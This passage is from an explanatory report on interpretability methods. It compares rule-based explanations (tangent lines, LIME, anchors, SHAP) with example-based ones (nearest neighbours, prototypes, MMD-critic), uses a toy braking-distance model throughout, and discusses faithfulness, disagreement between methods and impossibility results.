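# Explaining machine learning predictions through the model or through the data, and the search for a vocabulary that humans and models share

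## What it means to explain a prediction, and at which level

Machine learning is a way of programming computers by giving them examples from which they work out a pattern. The resulting model makes predictions, such as that a photograph shows a cat or that a patient has the flu. Explaining a prediction means giving a person an account of why the model produced that output rather than another. Explainable AI, or interpretability, is the field that studies such accounts.

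*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) notes that machine learning has no consistent definition of an explanation and settles for the everyday idea of an answer to a why-question. People answer why-questions in at least two ways. A doctor who suspects a certain illness may cite a rule about which symptoms go with which disease, or recall a patient from years ago who had the same symptoms, an illustration that appears in *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023). A model's predictions can also be explained in both ways, and to compare them a reader needs to know roughly how a model makes predictions.

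### How a model comes to make predictions

A trained model is a function that takes numbers and returns numbers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a colour photograph 100 pixels wide and 100 high. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the photograph is a list of 30,000 numbers. A model that tells cats from dogs turns that list into a 1 for a cat or a 0 for a dog.

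What the function does with the list depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside it. At the start they are useless. Training improves them. A program runs the model on examples with known answers, scores the errors with a loss function (a formula whose value grows as the outputs stray from the right answers), and changes the parameters so that the loss shrinks. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, write the goal in standard notation, which in half-words reads:

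θ̂ = the θ that makes (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) as small as possible

Here f is the model, θ is its parameters, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and correct answer of training example i, ℓ is the loss on one example, and N is the number of examples. Hanada insists that this is conceptually the same as fitting a line to points on a graph. The one extra precaution is to keep some test data out of training, since a model could score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them and still predict badly on new ones.

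Supervised learning is learning from inputs paired with correct answers. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that language models and game-playing systems learn this way, as image classifiers do, and that these systems differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the correct answers. If so, most of what people now call AI can be described as a function fitted to examples.

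The function in such systems is usually a deep neural network, which computes in many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results form the list for the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and the pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an item such as a word, usually learned in training so that similar items have similar lists.

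Training reduces the loss by using its gradient, a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) describes the usual procedure: calculate the slopes layer by layer from the output back to the input, then adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions the model works, but nobody has written down why. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of large language models at tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for a person to read through.

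### A model with one parameter

A much smaller model will do for most of the arguments about explanation. Suppose someone wants to predict a car's braking distance from its speed, in arbitrary units, and assumes the form f(x) = w·x². Here x is the speed, and w is the only parameter. Three past cases are on record:

| Case | Speed | Actual distance | Fitted distance | Actual minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
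| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The fitted distances come from least squares, a method that takes the loss to be the sum of the squared errors. For these cases the loss is

L(w) = (w − 1)² + (w − 3)² + (4w − 8)²

and its slope is 36w − 72. The slope is zero where w = 36/18 = 2, and that is the bottom of the curve. A program that knew no algebra would get there by gradient descent. Starting from w = 0 it would find a slope of −72, and with a step size of 0.01 it would move to w = 0.72, then to about 1.18, and so on towards 2. Some loss remains even at the best w. Cars A and B travelled at the same speed and stopped at different distances, so no function of speed alone could get both right.

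At speed 3, which none of the three cars reached, the model predicts f(3) = 2·9 = 18. This is the prediction we want to explain.

The model f(x) = 2x² is a useful example because readers already understand it fully. They can check every explanation against everything there is to know about the model, including the data that produced it. With a network of a hundred billion parameters, readers can seldom tell whether an explanation is good, because they have no understandable description of the network to compare it with.

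### Rules and cases

The prediction of 18 came from a formula, and the 2 in that formula came from three cases. An explanation can start from the formula or from the cases.

A model-level explanation describes how the model's output depends on its input, usually with a simplified rule that holds near one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a flu diagnosis, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Feature attributions are scores for how much each input feature counts for or against a prediction. The rule can also be a small model. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a simple, transparent model that closely imitates the opaque one over some region of the possible inputs. If that region is a small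 neighbourhood of one input, the simple model is called a local surrogate.

A data-level explanation points to examples. As Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) write in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, "the explanation's format is a data point". Some methods retrieve the examples most similar to the input. Others look for the training examples that most influenced the model, and influence functions are one way to estimate that influence. The two approaches can select different examples, because a training example may closely resemble the input yet have had almost no effect on the model's parameters. Other methods present prototypes, which are examples typical of a class or a whole data set and are often chosen without using the model.

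Even "closest" needs a definition. Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel measures how alike the photographs are but reveals little about the model. Poché and colleagues describe methods that instead compare activations in the network's last hidden layer, so two inputs count as similar when the network represents them similarly.

Explanations by rule and explanations by case rely on many of the same techniques. To score the pixels of a photograph, a researcher can cover some of them with a grey square; to score the training photographs, the researcher can delete one and retrain the model. In both cases, the researcher records how the prediction changes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this parallel through most of the popular methods and conclude that the methods differ much more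 in perspective than in technique. That seems right about the mathematics, but it doesn't determine which explanation to give. A person who asks why the model predicted "cat" learns something quite different from a patch of highlighted fur than from a picture of another cat.

Many researchers reserve the term "model-level" for accounts of the whole model, which excludes a rule about one prediction. In work on networks that process graphs, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) contrasts explanations of individual predictions with "model-level" summaries of what the model has learned over an entire data set. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term for generic rules that apply to any input. Singh and colleagues distinguish "local" from "global" explanation, and a variant of the same paper, *Interpretability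 in the Era of Large Language Models*, calls these "instance-level" and "model-level". This report uses "model-level" more broadly, for any statement about the model's behaviour, however small the region where it holds, and contrasts it with explanations that point to data.

There are reasons for this choice. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) argues that the literature already uses "model-level" for two different things, and that even an explanation of a single decision is meant to convey something general about the model. A doctor who learns that sneezing counted towards "flu" for one patient has learned little unless she can also infer something about how the model would classify the same patient without the sneeze, or the next patient who sneezes.

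### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be wrong about the model or fail to convince people, and these two failures are independent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose a driver is told that the braking model gives 18 because the road was wet. The explanation is unfaithful because the model has no input for the road, but the driver may well find it plausible.

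An explanation can also be faithful to the model but wrong about the world. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a weather system whose explanation for predicting rain is that the god of thunder is angry. This is wrong as meteorology, but if the system does base its forecasts on the god's mood, the explanation is faithful, and it is the one the system's designer most needs to know.

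Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are convincing but misleading. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasons. Researchers can't rule this out by checking that explanations improve people's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as separate from faithfulness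 and plausibility.

Language models have made the distinction more pressing, since they explain themselves in fluent prose on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people often found these self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, describes a test in which other models tried to predict a language model's behaviour with and without its self-explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore help predict what the model will do. It is harder to establish whether they describe the computation behind that behaviour, and better predictions alone cannot show that they do.

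Demanding perfect faithfulness would be a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is the complete description of the model. The braking model can be described completely in one line, but a complete description of a large network would be too complex to serve as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Faithfulness is as important for examples as for rules. A training case presented as the reason for a prediction should be one that influenced the model.

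### Two questions

We can explain to a person why the braking model predicts 18 by giving them a short rule or real cases. A short rule distorts a complicated model, while cases leave the person to work out what they show.

The other question is what vocabulary to give the answer in. Drivers talk about speed and distance, and these are also the only quantities in the braking model, so here the human vocabulary and the model's coincide. Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2016 that the two need not coincide. Their explanations of text classifiers mention the presence or absence of words, which people can read, while the classifier itself may work on embeddings, which people cannot, so the explanation is already a translation. Further inside a network, there may be no obvious human terms to translate into, because activations come without labels and need not match the concepts people use. This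 leaves open which vocabulary, if any, can describe the inner workings of a large network.

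## The case for a simple rule that holds near one prediction

A loan applicant who learns that a model turned her down mainly because of two missed payments can check the bank's records, dispute them, or pay on time next year. A printout of the model's parameters would give her none of these options. People who favour model-level explanations start from uses like these and conclude that an explanation has to be short. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even a linear formula stops being understandable when it gives weight to hundreds of features.

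A short rule can rarely describe a complicated model everywhere, but explaining one prediction only requires a rule that holds near that prediction. Many complicated functions look almost straight over a small enough region, so such a rule can be both simple and accurate.

### A straight line for a curved model

The braking model f(x) = 2x² predicts a distance of 18 at speed 3. Its slope at speed x is 4x, which makes 12 at speed 3, and the straight line that touches the curve there is

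12x − 18

Near speed 3, each extra unit of speed adds about 12 units of distance. At speed 3.1 the rule gives 19.2 and the model gives 19.22, a negligible difference. At speed 1 the rule gives −6, which is impossible for a braking distance, while the model gives 2. The gap between the model and the rule is 2(x − 3)², so it quadruples whenever the distance from speed 3 doubles.

Lines other than the tangent are also reasonable. A line through the model's predictions at speeds 2 and 3 has slope 10, and a line through its predictions at speeds 3 and 4 has slope 14. Each describes the model fairly well over some range of speeds, so a complete explanation includes both the slope and the range.

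### How LIME finds a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. Unlike finding the tangent, it doesn't require a formula that a person can read, only the ability to run the model. It works in five steps.

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise. For a text these are its words, and for a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each part can be on (1) or off (0).
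2. Perturb the input. The program makes thousands of variants by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Query the model on every variant and record the output.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original. The weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, using at most K parts. The program first picks the K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then sets their weights by least squares.

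Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as one objective:

ξ(x) = the g in G that makes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) as small as possible

Here f is the model, x is the input, and G is a family of simple models such as linear formulas. The fidelity loss L sums πₓ · (f − g)² over all variants, where πₓ is a variant's closeness weight and f − g is the difference between the model's output and the rule's. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of weights in a formula. In the version above, Ω(g) is infinite for any formula with more than K parts.

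The braking model has a single numerical input, so there is nothing to switch off, but the same weighted fit works on it. Suppose the program queries speeds 2, 3 and 4 and gets 8, 18 and 32. With σ = 1, the closeness weights are about 0.37, 1 and 0.37, and the best line is 12x − 17.15. Its slope matches the tangent's, but at speed 3 the line gives 18.85 instead of 18 because the fit also includes the two outer points. A smaller σ would bring the line closer to the tangent.

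Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models whose features they already knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, and made sure that each model used at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on small models, but it can't show whether LIME works on large networks, where nobody has a list of the right words to compare with.

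The most persuasive example in the 2016 paper is a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy score did not reveal. A person with no training in statistics could see from a list of six or ten words that something was wrong.

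Ribeiro and colleagues also name two cases where the method must fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear rule will fit it. In the second case, the program can at least measure the misfit on the variants of the input it generated and report it to the user.

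### Anchors, or rules with a stated range

A linear rule does not show where it stops holding. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates the problem with a model that rates the sentiment of sentences. LIME's explanation for "This movie is not bad" gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that to a sentence with "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to count as positive there too.

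Their remedy is an if-then rule, which they call an anchor. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which describes an early version of the method, gives an example from census data. A model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and for one man it predicts that he doesn't. The anchor for this prediction is that if a person's education went no further than high school, the model predicts $50,000 or less. If the man's other details changed, the prediction would almost always stay the same.

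Two numbers describe the quality of an anchor A for an input x:

precision(A) = the share of inputs satisfying A for which the model predicts the same as for x

coverage(A) = the share of all inputs that satisfy A

Both shares are measured over inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, such as rows of the census file. A rule that lists every detail about one man is perfectly precise but applies to nobody else. The program therefore looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, 95% in *Anchors*. It can't try every combination of conditions, so it starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, using its queries on the candidates that look most precise.

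The census model consisted of 400 decision trees, yet two anchors covered 65% of the inputs. In the same paper, an anchor for a photograph of a zebra left out its head and some of its legs. The network still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time when the program replaced everything outside the anchor with parts of other pictures.

An anchor for the braking model needs a yes-or-no question, such as whether the car stops within 20 units. At speed 3 it does, and one anchor is "speed at most 3.1". This rule is always right, and if speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 4, it covers 77.5% of them. The driver knows exactly where the rule applies, but the rule leaves out that one more unit of speed adds about 12 units of distance. In a user study, people predicted a model's behaviour more precisely with anchors than with linear rules, but a driver who wants to know how much to slow down needs the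 slope.

### Shapley values, or fair shares of a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each feature a share of the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and a baseline prediction, usually the average over some data set. The share of feature i is

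φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change so that the sum is its average over every order in which the features could be added.

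Suppose the braking model had a second input for the road and doubled the distance when the road was wet. At speed 3 on a wet road, it would predict 36. The baseline is a car at speed 1 on a dry road, for which it predicts 2. If we change speed first, the prediction rises from 2 to 18, and the wet road then raises it to 36, so speed adds 16 and the road adds 18. If we change the road first, the road adds only 2 and speed adds 32. Averaging the two orders gives 24 to speed and 10 to the road, which add up to 34, the difference between 36 and 2.

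Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have a certain set of properties among methods that add up a score for each feature. The scores must sum to the prediction. A missing feature must get zero. And if someone changes the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. They also showed that a program can compute the values with LIME's own machinery, a weighted linear regression, if it swaps LIME's closeness weights for

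(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features that are switched on and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The name of this version is Kernel SHAP.

LIME gives little weight to a variant with nearly everything switched off, because it is far from the original. The SHAP formula gives it as much weight as a variant with nearly everything switched on. SHAP therefore describes how one prediction differs from a baseline, which may be far from the input, rather than how the model behaves in a small region around the input.

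Computing v(S) is also difficult because most models can't run with an input missing. Programs usually fill the gap with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, listed this among the field's open problems, because the model then has to make predictions for cases that never occur. A program might combine one person's age of 20 with another's thirty years of work experience. The model wasn't trained on such people, and its predictions for them can distort the explanation.

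### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

LIME, anchors and the tangent all buy simplicity with a restriction on where the rule applies. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe this as a trade-off between complexity, which is how much a person has to take in, fidelity, which is how closely the rule matches the model, and coverage, which is the size of the region where it is meant to hold. For the braking model the trade-off is easy to calculate:

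| Rule | Speeds covered | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 12x − 18 | 2.9 to 3.1 | 0.02 |
| 12x − 18 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 12x − 18 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 12x − 18 | 1 to 5 | 8 |
| 2x² | all | 0 |

The rule in the last row avoids the errors by including a squared term, but this makes it identical to the model. A large network can't be explained this way.

Poyiadzi and colleagues tried the same thing on a small neural network that sorted points on a plane into two classes. They drew circles of different sizes around one point and fitted a simple linear classifier inside each. The first feature had a positive weight in the largest circle but a negative weight in smaller ones. So whether that feature seemed to count for or against the prediction depended on the radius, which somebody had to choose.

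Poyiadzi and colleagues propose that users look at a range of radii. If a weight keeps the same sign over a wide range, a person can rely on the sign, and if it flips, that is useful to know. This seems better than reporting one fit at a default width, though it loses some of the brevity that was the reason for using a rule.

### Do the rules stay the same from run to run?

LIME picks its variants at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. In the braking model, a line through the predictions at speeds a and b has slope 2(a + b). A run that queries speeds 2.8 and 3.1 gives a slope of 11.8, and one that queries 2.9 and 3.4 gives 12.6. The 2019 paper *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* identified several sources of uncertainty of this kind in LIME, and a year later Molnar and colleagues complained that many explanation methods gave no estimate of their own uncertainty.

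This objection has a fairly good answer. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the closeness weights to keep the noise small, and anyone who doubts it can run the method many times and report the spread. Poyiadzi and colleagues did this with 500 fits at each radius. More queries also reduce the noise, but they don't help with the choice of neighbourhood. A program that queries only speeds between 3 and 4 will settle on a slope near 14 however many queries it makes.

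### Do different methods agree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often found that two methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They were concerned when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, but not when the scores were just on different scales.

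Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four data sets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both used superpixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which use the model's slopes to score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers asked practitioners how they settled such conflicts, 86% of the answers were either personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or admissions that they didn't know.

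Defenders of these methods can reply that they measure different things. At speed 3 the tangent gives 12, the extra distance per unit of speed. SHAP gives 18 if the baseline is a standing car, and 16 if it is a car at speed 1. These numbers don't contradict each other. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) make the point at length in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*. They compared how six methods choose the variants on which they query the model. LIME picks variants near the input, another method picks them near the closest point where the prediction flips, and Kernel SHAP switches whole sets of features on and off. Because LIME and SHAP query different variants, it's not surprising that they gave conflicting explanations for one person in the census data. They argue that researchers had produced solutions before defining the problem.

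Researchers have since gone in two directions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more often. That may spare practitioners some frustration, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the disagreement as unavoidable. They argue that every method involves hidden choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the prediction with, and which variants count as near, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. This is sensible advice for researchers, but a loan applicant is unlikely to read the checklist.

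The reply also covers only honest disagreement, and Krishna and colleagues note that people can deliberately make such explanations misleading.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a user who knows what SHAP compares cannot reliably infer from a positive score for income, for example, that a higher income would raise the prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, that this inference can be no better than a guess.

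The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of functions of single features. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each feature's distance from a baseline by the model's average slope along the way.

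There are two further conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour the user wants to test for near the input, the set of possible models must include models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second condition.

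Under these conditions, take any two ways a model might behave near the input, say rising and falling. A user who sees only the feature's scores must decide between them. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what a person can achieve by tossing a coin.

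The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave differently, as the braking model can illustrate. With a baseline of speed 0, its score for speed is 18 − 0 = 18. Now imagine a faulty model that also predicts 0 at speed 0 and 18 at speed 3, but rises to 24 at speed 2.5 and then falls by 12 for every further unit of speed. Its score is also 18. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether going faster at speed 3 lengthens the braking distance, as in the first model, or shortens it, as in the second. The user can tell from the slope at speed 3, which is 12 in the first model and −12 in the second.

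The theorem doesn't cover LIME, plain slopes or anchors. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that slopes answer the question correctly for small enough changes, and anchors don't give scores at all. Accounts of the theorem often overstate its scope. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, summarise it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable demands.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which the networks people train may not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes did much better than guessing on some of the tables. No method did much better than guessing on images, but those tests scored single pixels, while LIME normally works with patches.

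*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls Bilodeau and colleagues' result unsurprising, since a linear explanation can't capture a highly non-linear model. It offers its own proof that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, then shows that scoring groups of features together can succeed. The criticism seems a little unfair, because Bilodeau and colleagues also use simple models in their proof. They show that for a family of one-variable curves, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

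They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a prediction, a program can vary those pixels and measure the output. In their example, about 20,000 queries detect a real effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works for testing a specific suspicion but not for a general search. It resembles LIME, which also learns about a region by querying the model there.

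### Do attributions reflect what the model learned?

A model that distinguished horses from cars had learned to rely on a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on the horse pictures, and an attribution method highlighted the watermark. This is a famous success story for attribution. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the method had detected the model's reliance on the watermark or would have highlighted any watermark.

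They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each and carried no information. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark carried no information.

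Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP, on test pictures with and without the mark. When the mark was present, the area it covered received about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. The mark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, while whether it had been a clue or decoration during training accounted for 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produced similar maps.

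Some of the importance assigned to the watermarks may have been deserved, because a network can react to a watermark it never learned to use, and a faithful explanation should then highlight it. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, scoring 0.87 rather than 0.90. But this doesn't explain why the attributions were nearly the same whether the watermark was a clue or a decoration, when the networks behaved very differently in the two cases.

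In another test, which is harder to explain away, they reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones, which leaves the picture unchanged. Several methods had scored the watermark as more important than its surroundings, but after the reversal they scored it as less important. The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests why. It multiplies the slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, a pixel with a high number tends to get a high score.

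The study used one type of network with default settings, and it left out LIME and anchors. It is still the most serious recent evidence against reading a heat map as a record of what a model has learned. It also casts doubt on earlier successes, since a tumour or watermark that stands out to the eye would have received a high score whatever the model had learned.

### Why not start with a simple model?

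In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew the more radical conclusion that decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment should rely on models people can read from the start. She argued that if a simple rule matched the complex model everywhere, nobody would need the complex model, and that otherwise the rule is wrong somewhere and the person relying on it can't tell where. She denies that readable models must be much less accurate.

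Lundberg and Lee had granted part of this in 2017, when they wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The disagreement is about which problems simple models can handle. A year before Rudin, Ribeiro and colleagues argued in *Anchors* that almost no readable set of rules can handle text or images, because there are too many possible inputs, and that readable models are often not accurate enough on other kinds of data. Molnar and colleagues add that a linear model with hundreds of features, or a deep decision tree, isn't readable.

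Rudin's argument is stronger for data in tables. Two anchors reproduce what 400 trees predict for 65% of a census file, so a slightly longer list of rules might replace the trees altogether, and an organisation that makes decisions about people should have to try. Photographs and free text don't come with a short list of columns for a readable formula to weigh. For these, a local rule remains useful for catching gross errors, such as a classifier that relies on the word "Posting", as long as someone checks the rule by changing the input and running the model again.

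## The case for examples as a language people and models share

A local rule can only use features that somebody has already picked out, such as words, patches of a picture or columns in a table. This is why LIME can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". But most people would see the reason for the label at once if the photograph were shown next to three other sepia ones.

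People who favour data-level explanations see a general advantage here. Their argument goes like this:

1. A person and a model can take in the same object, such as a photograph, a sentence or a patient's record.
2. So someone can show an example to a person and run the model on it without first naming a concept.
3. A description in words loses detail, but an example is the input itself, so it loses nothing to paraphrase.
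4. A model may have learned concepts for which people have no words.
5. Examples are therefore a better way than words to convey what a model has learned.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) make this case in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* using GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each layer consists of units, also known as neurons, and each unit produces one number, its activation. Olah and colleagues built a "semantic dictionary" that pairs every unit with a picture that activates it strongly. For any spot in a photograph, the dictionary lists the most active units first. At a Labrador's head, it shows small pictures resembling a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur instead of the list of numbers the network uses.

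Olah and colleagues object to replacing the pictures with those words. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear units, which seem to respond to slightly different degrees of droop, ear lengths and surroundings, and calling them all "floppy ear" loses these differences. Other patterns, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, look familiar but have no good name. A network may also learn patterns so alien to people that words could not describe them at all. Olah and colleagues conclude that examples convey a network's "foreign abstractions" more naturally than human language does.

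The floppy-ear example is a good argument against one-word labels but a weaker one against words in general, since Olah and colleagues describe the differences between the units in half a sentence. The alien patterns they mention would be a better argument, but Olah and colleagues give no example of one.

The argument also needs an assumption that isn't on the list, which is that a person and a model given the same picture respond to the same thing in it. If they don't, sharing the picture doesn't give them a shared language.

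### Nearest neighbours

The simplest explanation by example is the past case most similar to the new one. The braking model predicts that a car at speed 3 will stop after 18 units. Cars A and B travelled at speed 1 and car C at speed 2, so C is the nearest neighbour. The explanation is that car C, at speed 2, stopped after 8 units.

A driver can check this fact, but can't get from it to 18 without further assumptions. A driver who thinks braking distance grows in proportion to speed will get 8 × 3/2 = 12. One who thinks it grows with the square of the speed will get 8 × 9/4 = 18.

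For photographs, a program usually measures similarity in the network's representation. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) runs a new input through a network trained in the ordinary way and finds the training cases with the closest activations at each layer. The training data support the prediction if these neighbours mostly belong to the predicted class, but the user has reason to doubt it if they belong to other classes.

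The choice of space can change which case is nearest. The version of the braking model that doubles the distance on a wet road predicts 18 for a car at speed 3 on a dry road. Most drivers would call a car at speed 2 on a dry road a closer match than one at speed 2 on a wet road. But the model predicts 8 for the dry road and 16 for the wet one, so the car on the wet road is closer if we measure by the model's output. Neighbours chosen by output are more faithful to the model, but a person may not see why they are neighbours.

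### Prototypes and criticisms

A person who wants to understand a whole data set, or everything a model puts in one class, can look at prototypes, which are typical cases. The neighbours of one input are not enough for this. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone rarely suffice, and that people also need "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes fail to represent.

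Their method, MMD-critic, looks for a small set of prototypes that stands in well for all the data. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy, which Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, writes out as

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here the x's are the n cases in the data, the z's are the m prototypes, and each sum runs over all pairs. The function k measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between the cases and γ sets how fast similarity fades, so identical cases have similarity 1 and distant ones nearly 0. The sum over x's alone doesn't depend on the prototypes. The sum that mixes x's and z's lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes resemble many cases, and the sum over z's raises it when the prototypes resemble each other. There are too many possible sets to try,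 so the program adds one prototype at a time, always the one that lowers the discrepancy most. Under certain conditions on k, this gets at least 63% of the best possible score.

For the three cars, compared by speed with γ = 1, a single prototype at speed 1 gives a discrepancy of 0.14, and one at speed 2 gives 0.56. Car A (or B, which had the same speed) is therefore the prototype. To find criticisms, the program computes at each case

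f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

which is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It picks cases where f is far from zero in either direction, with a bonus for variety. With A as the only prototype, f is 0.21 at speed 2 and −0.21 at speed 1. In other words, A alone makes slow cars seem commoner than they are and leaves out the faster one. For two breeds of dog, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

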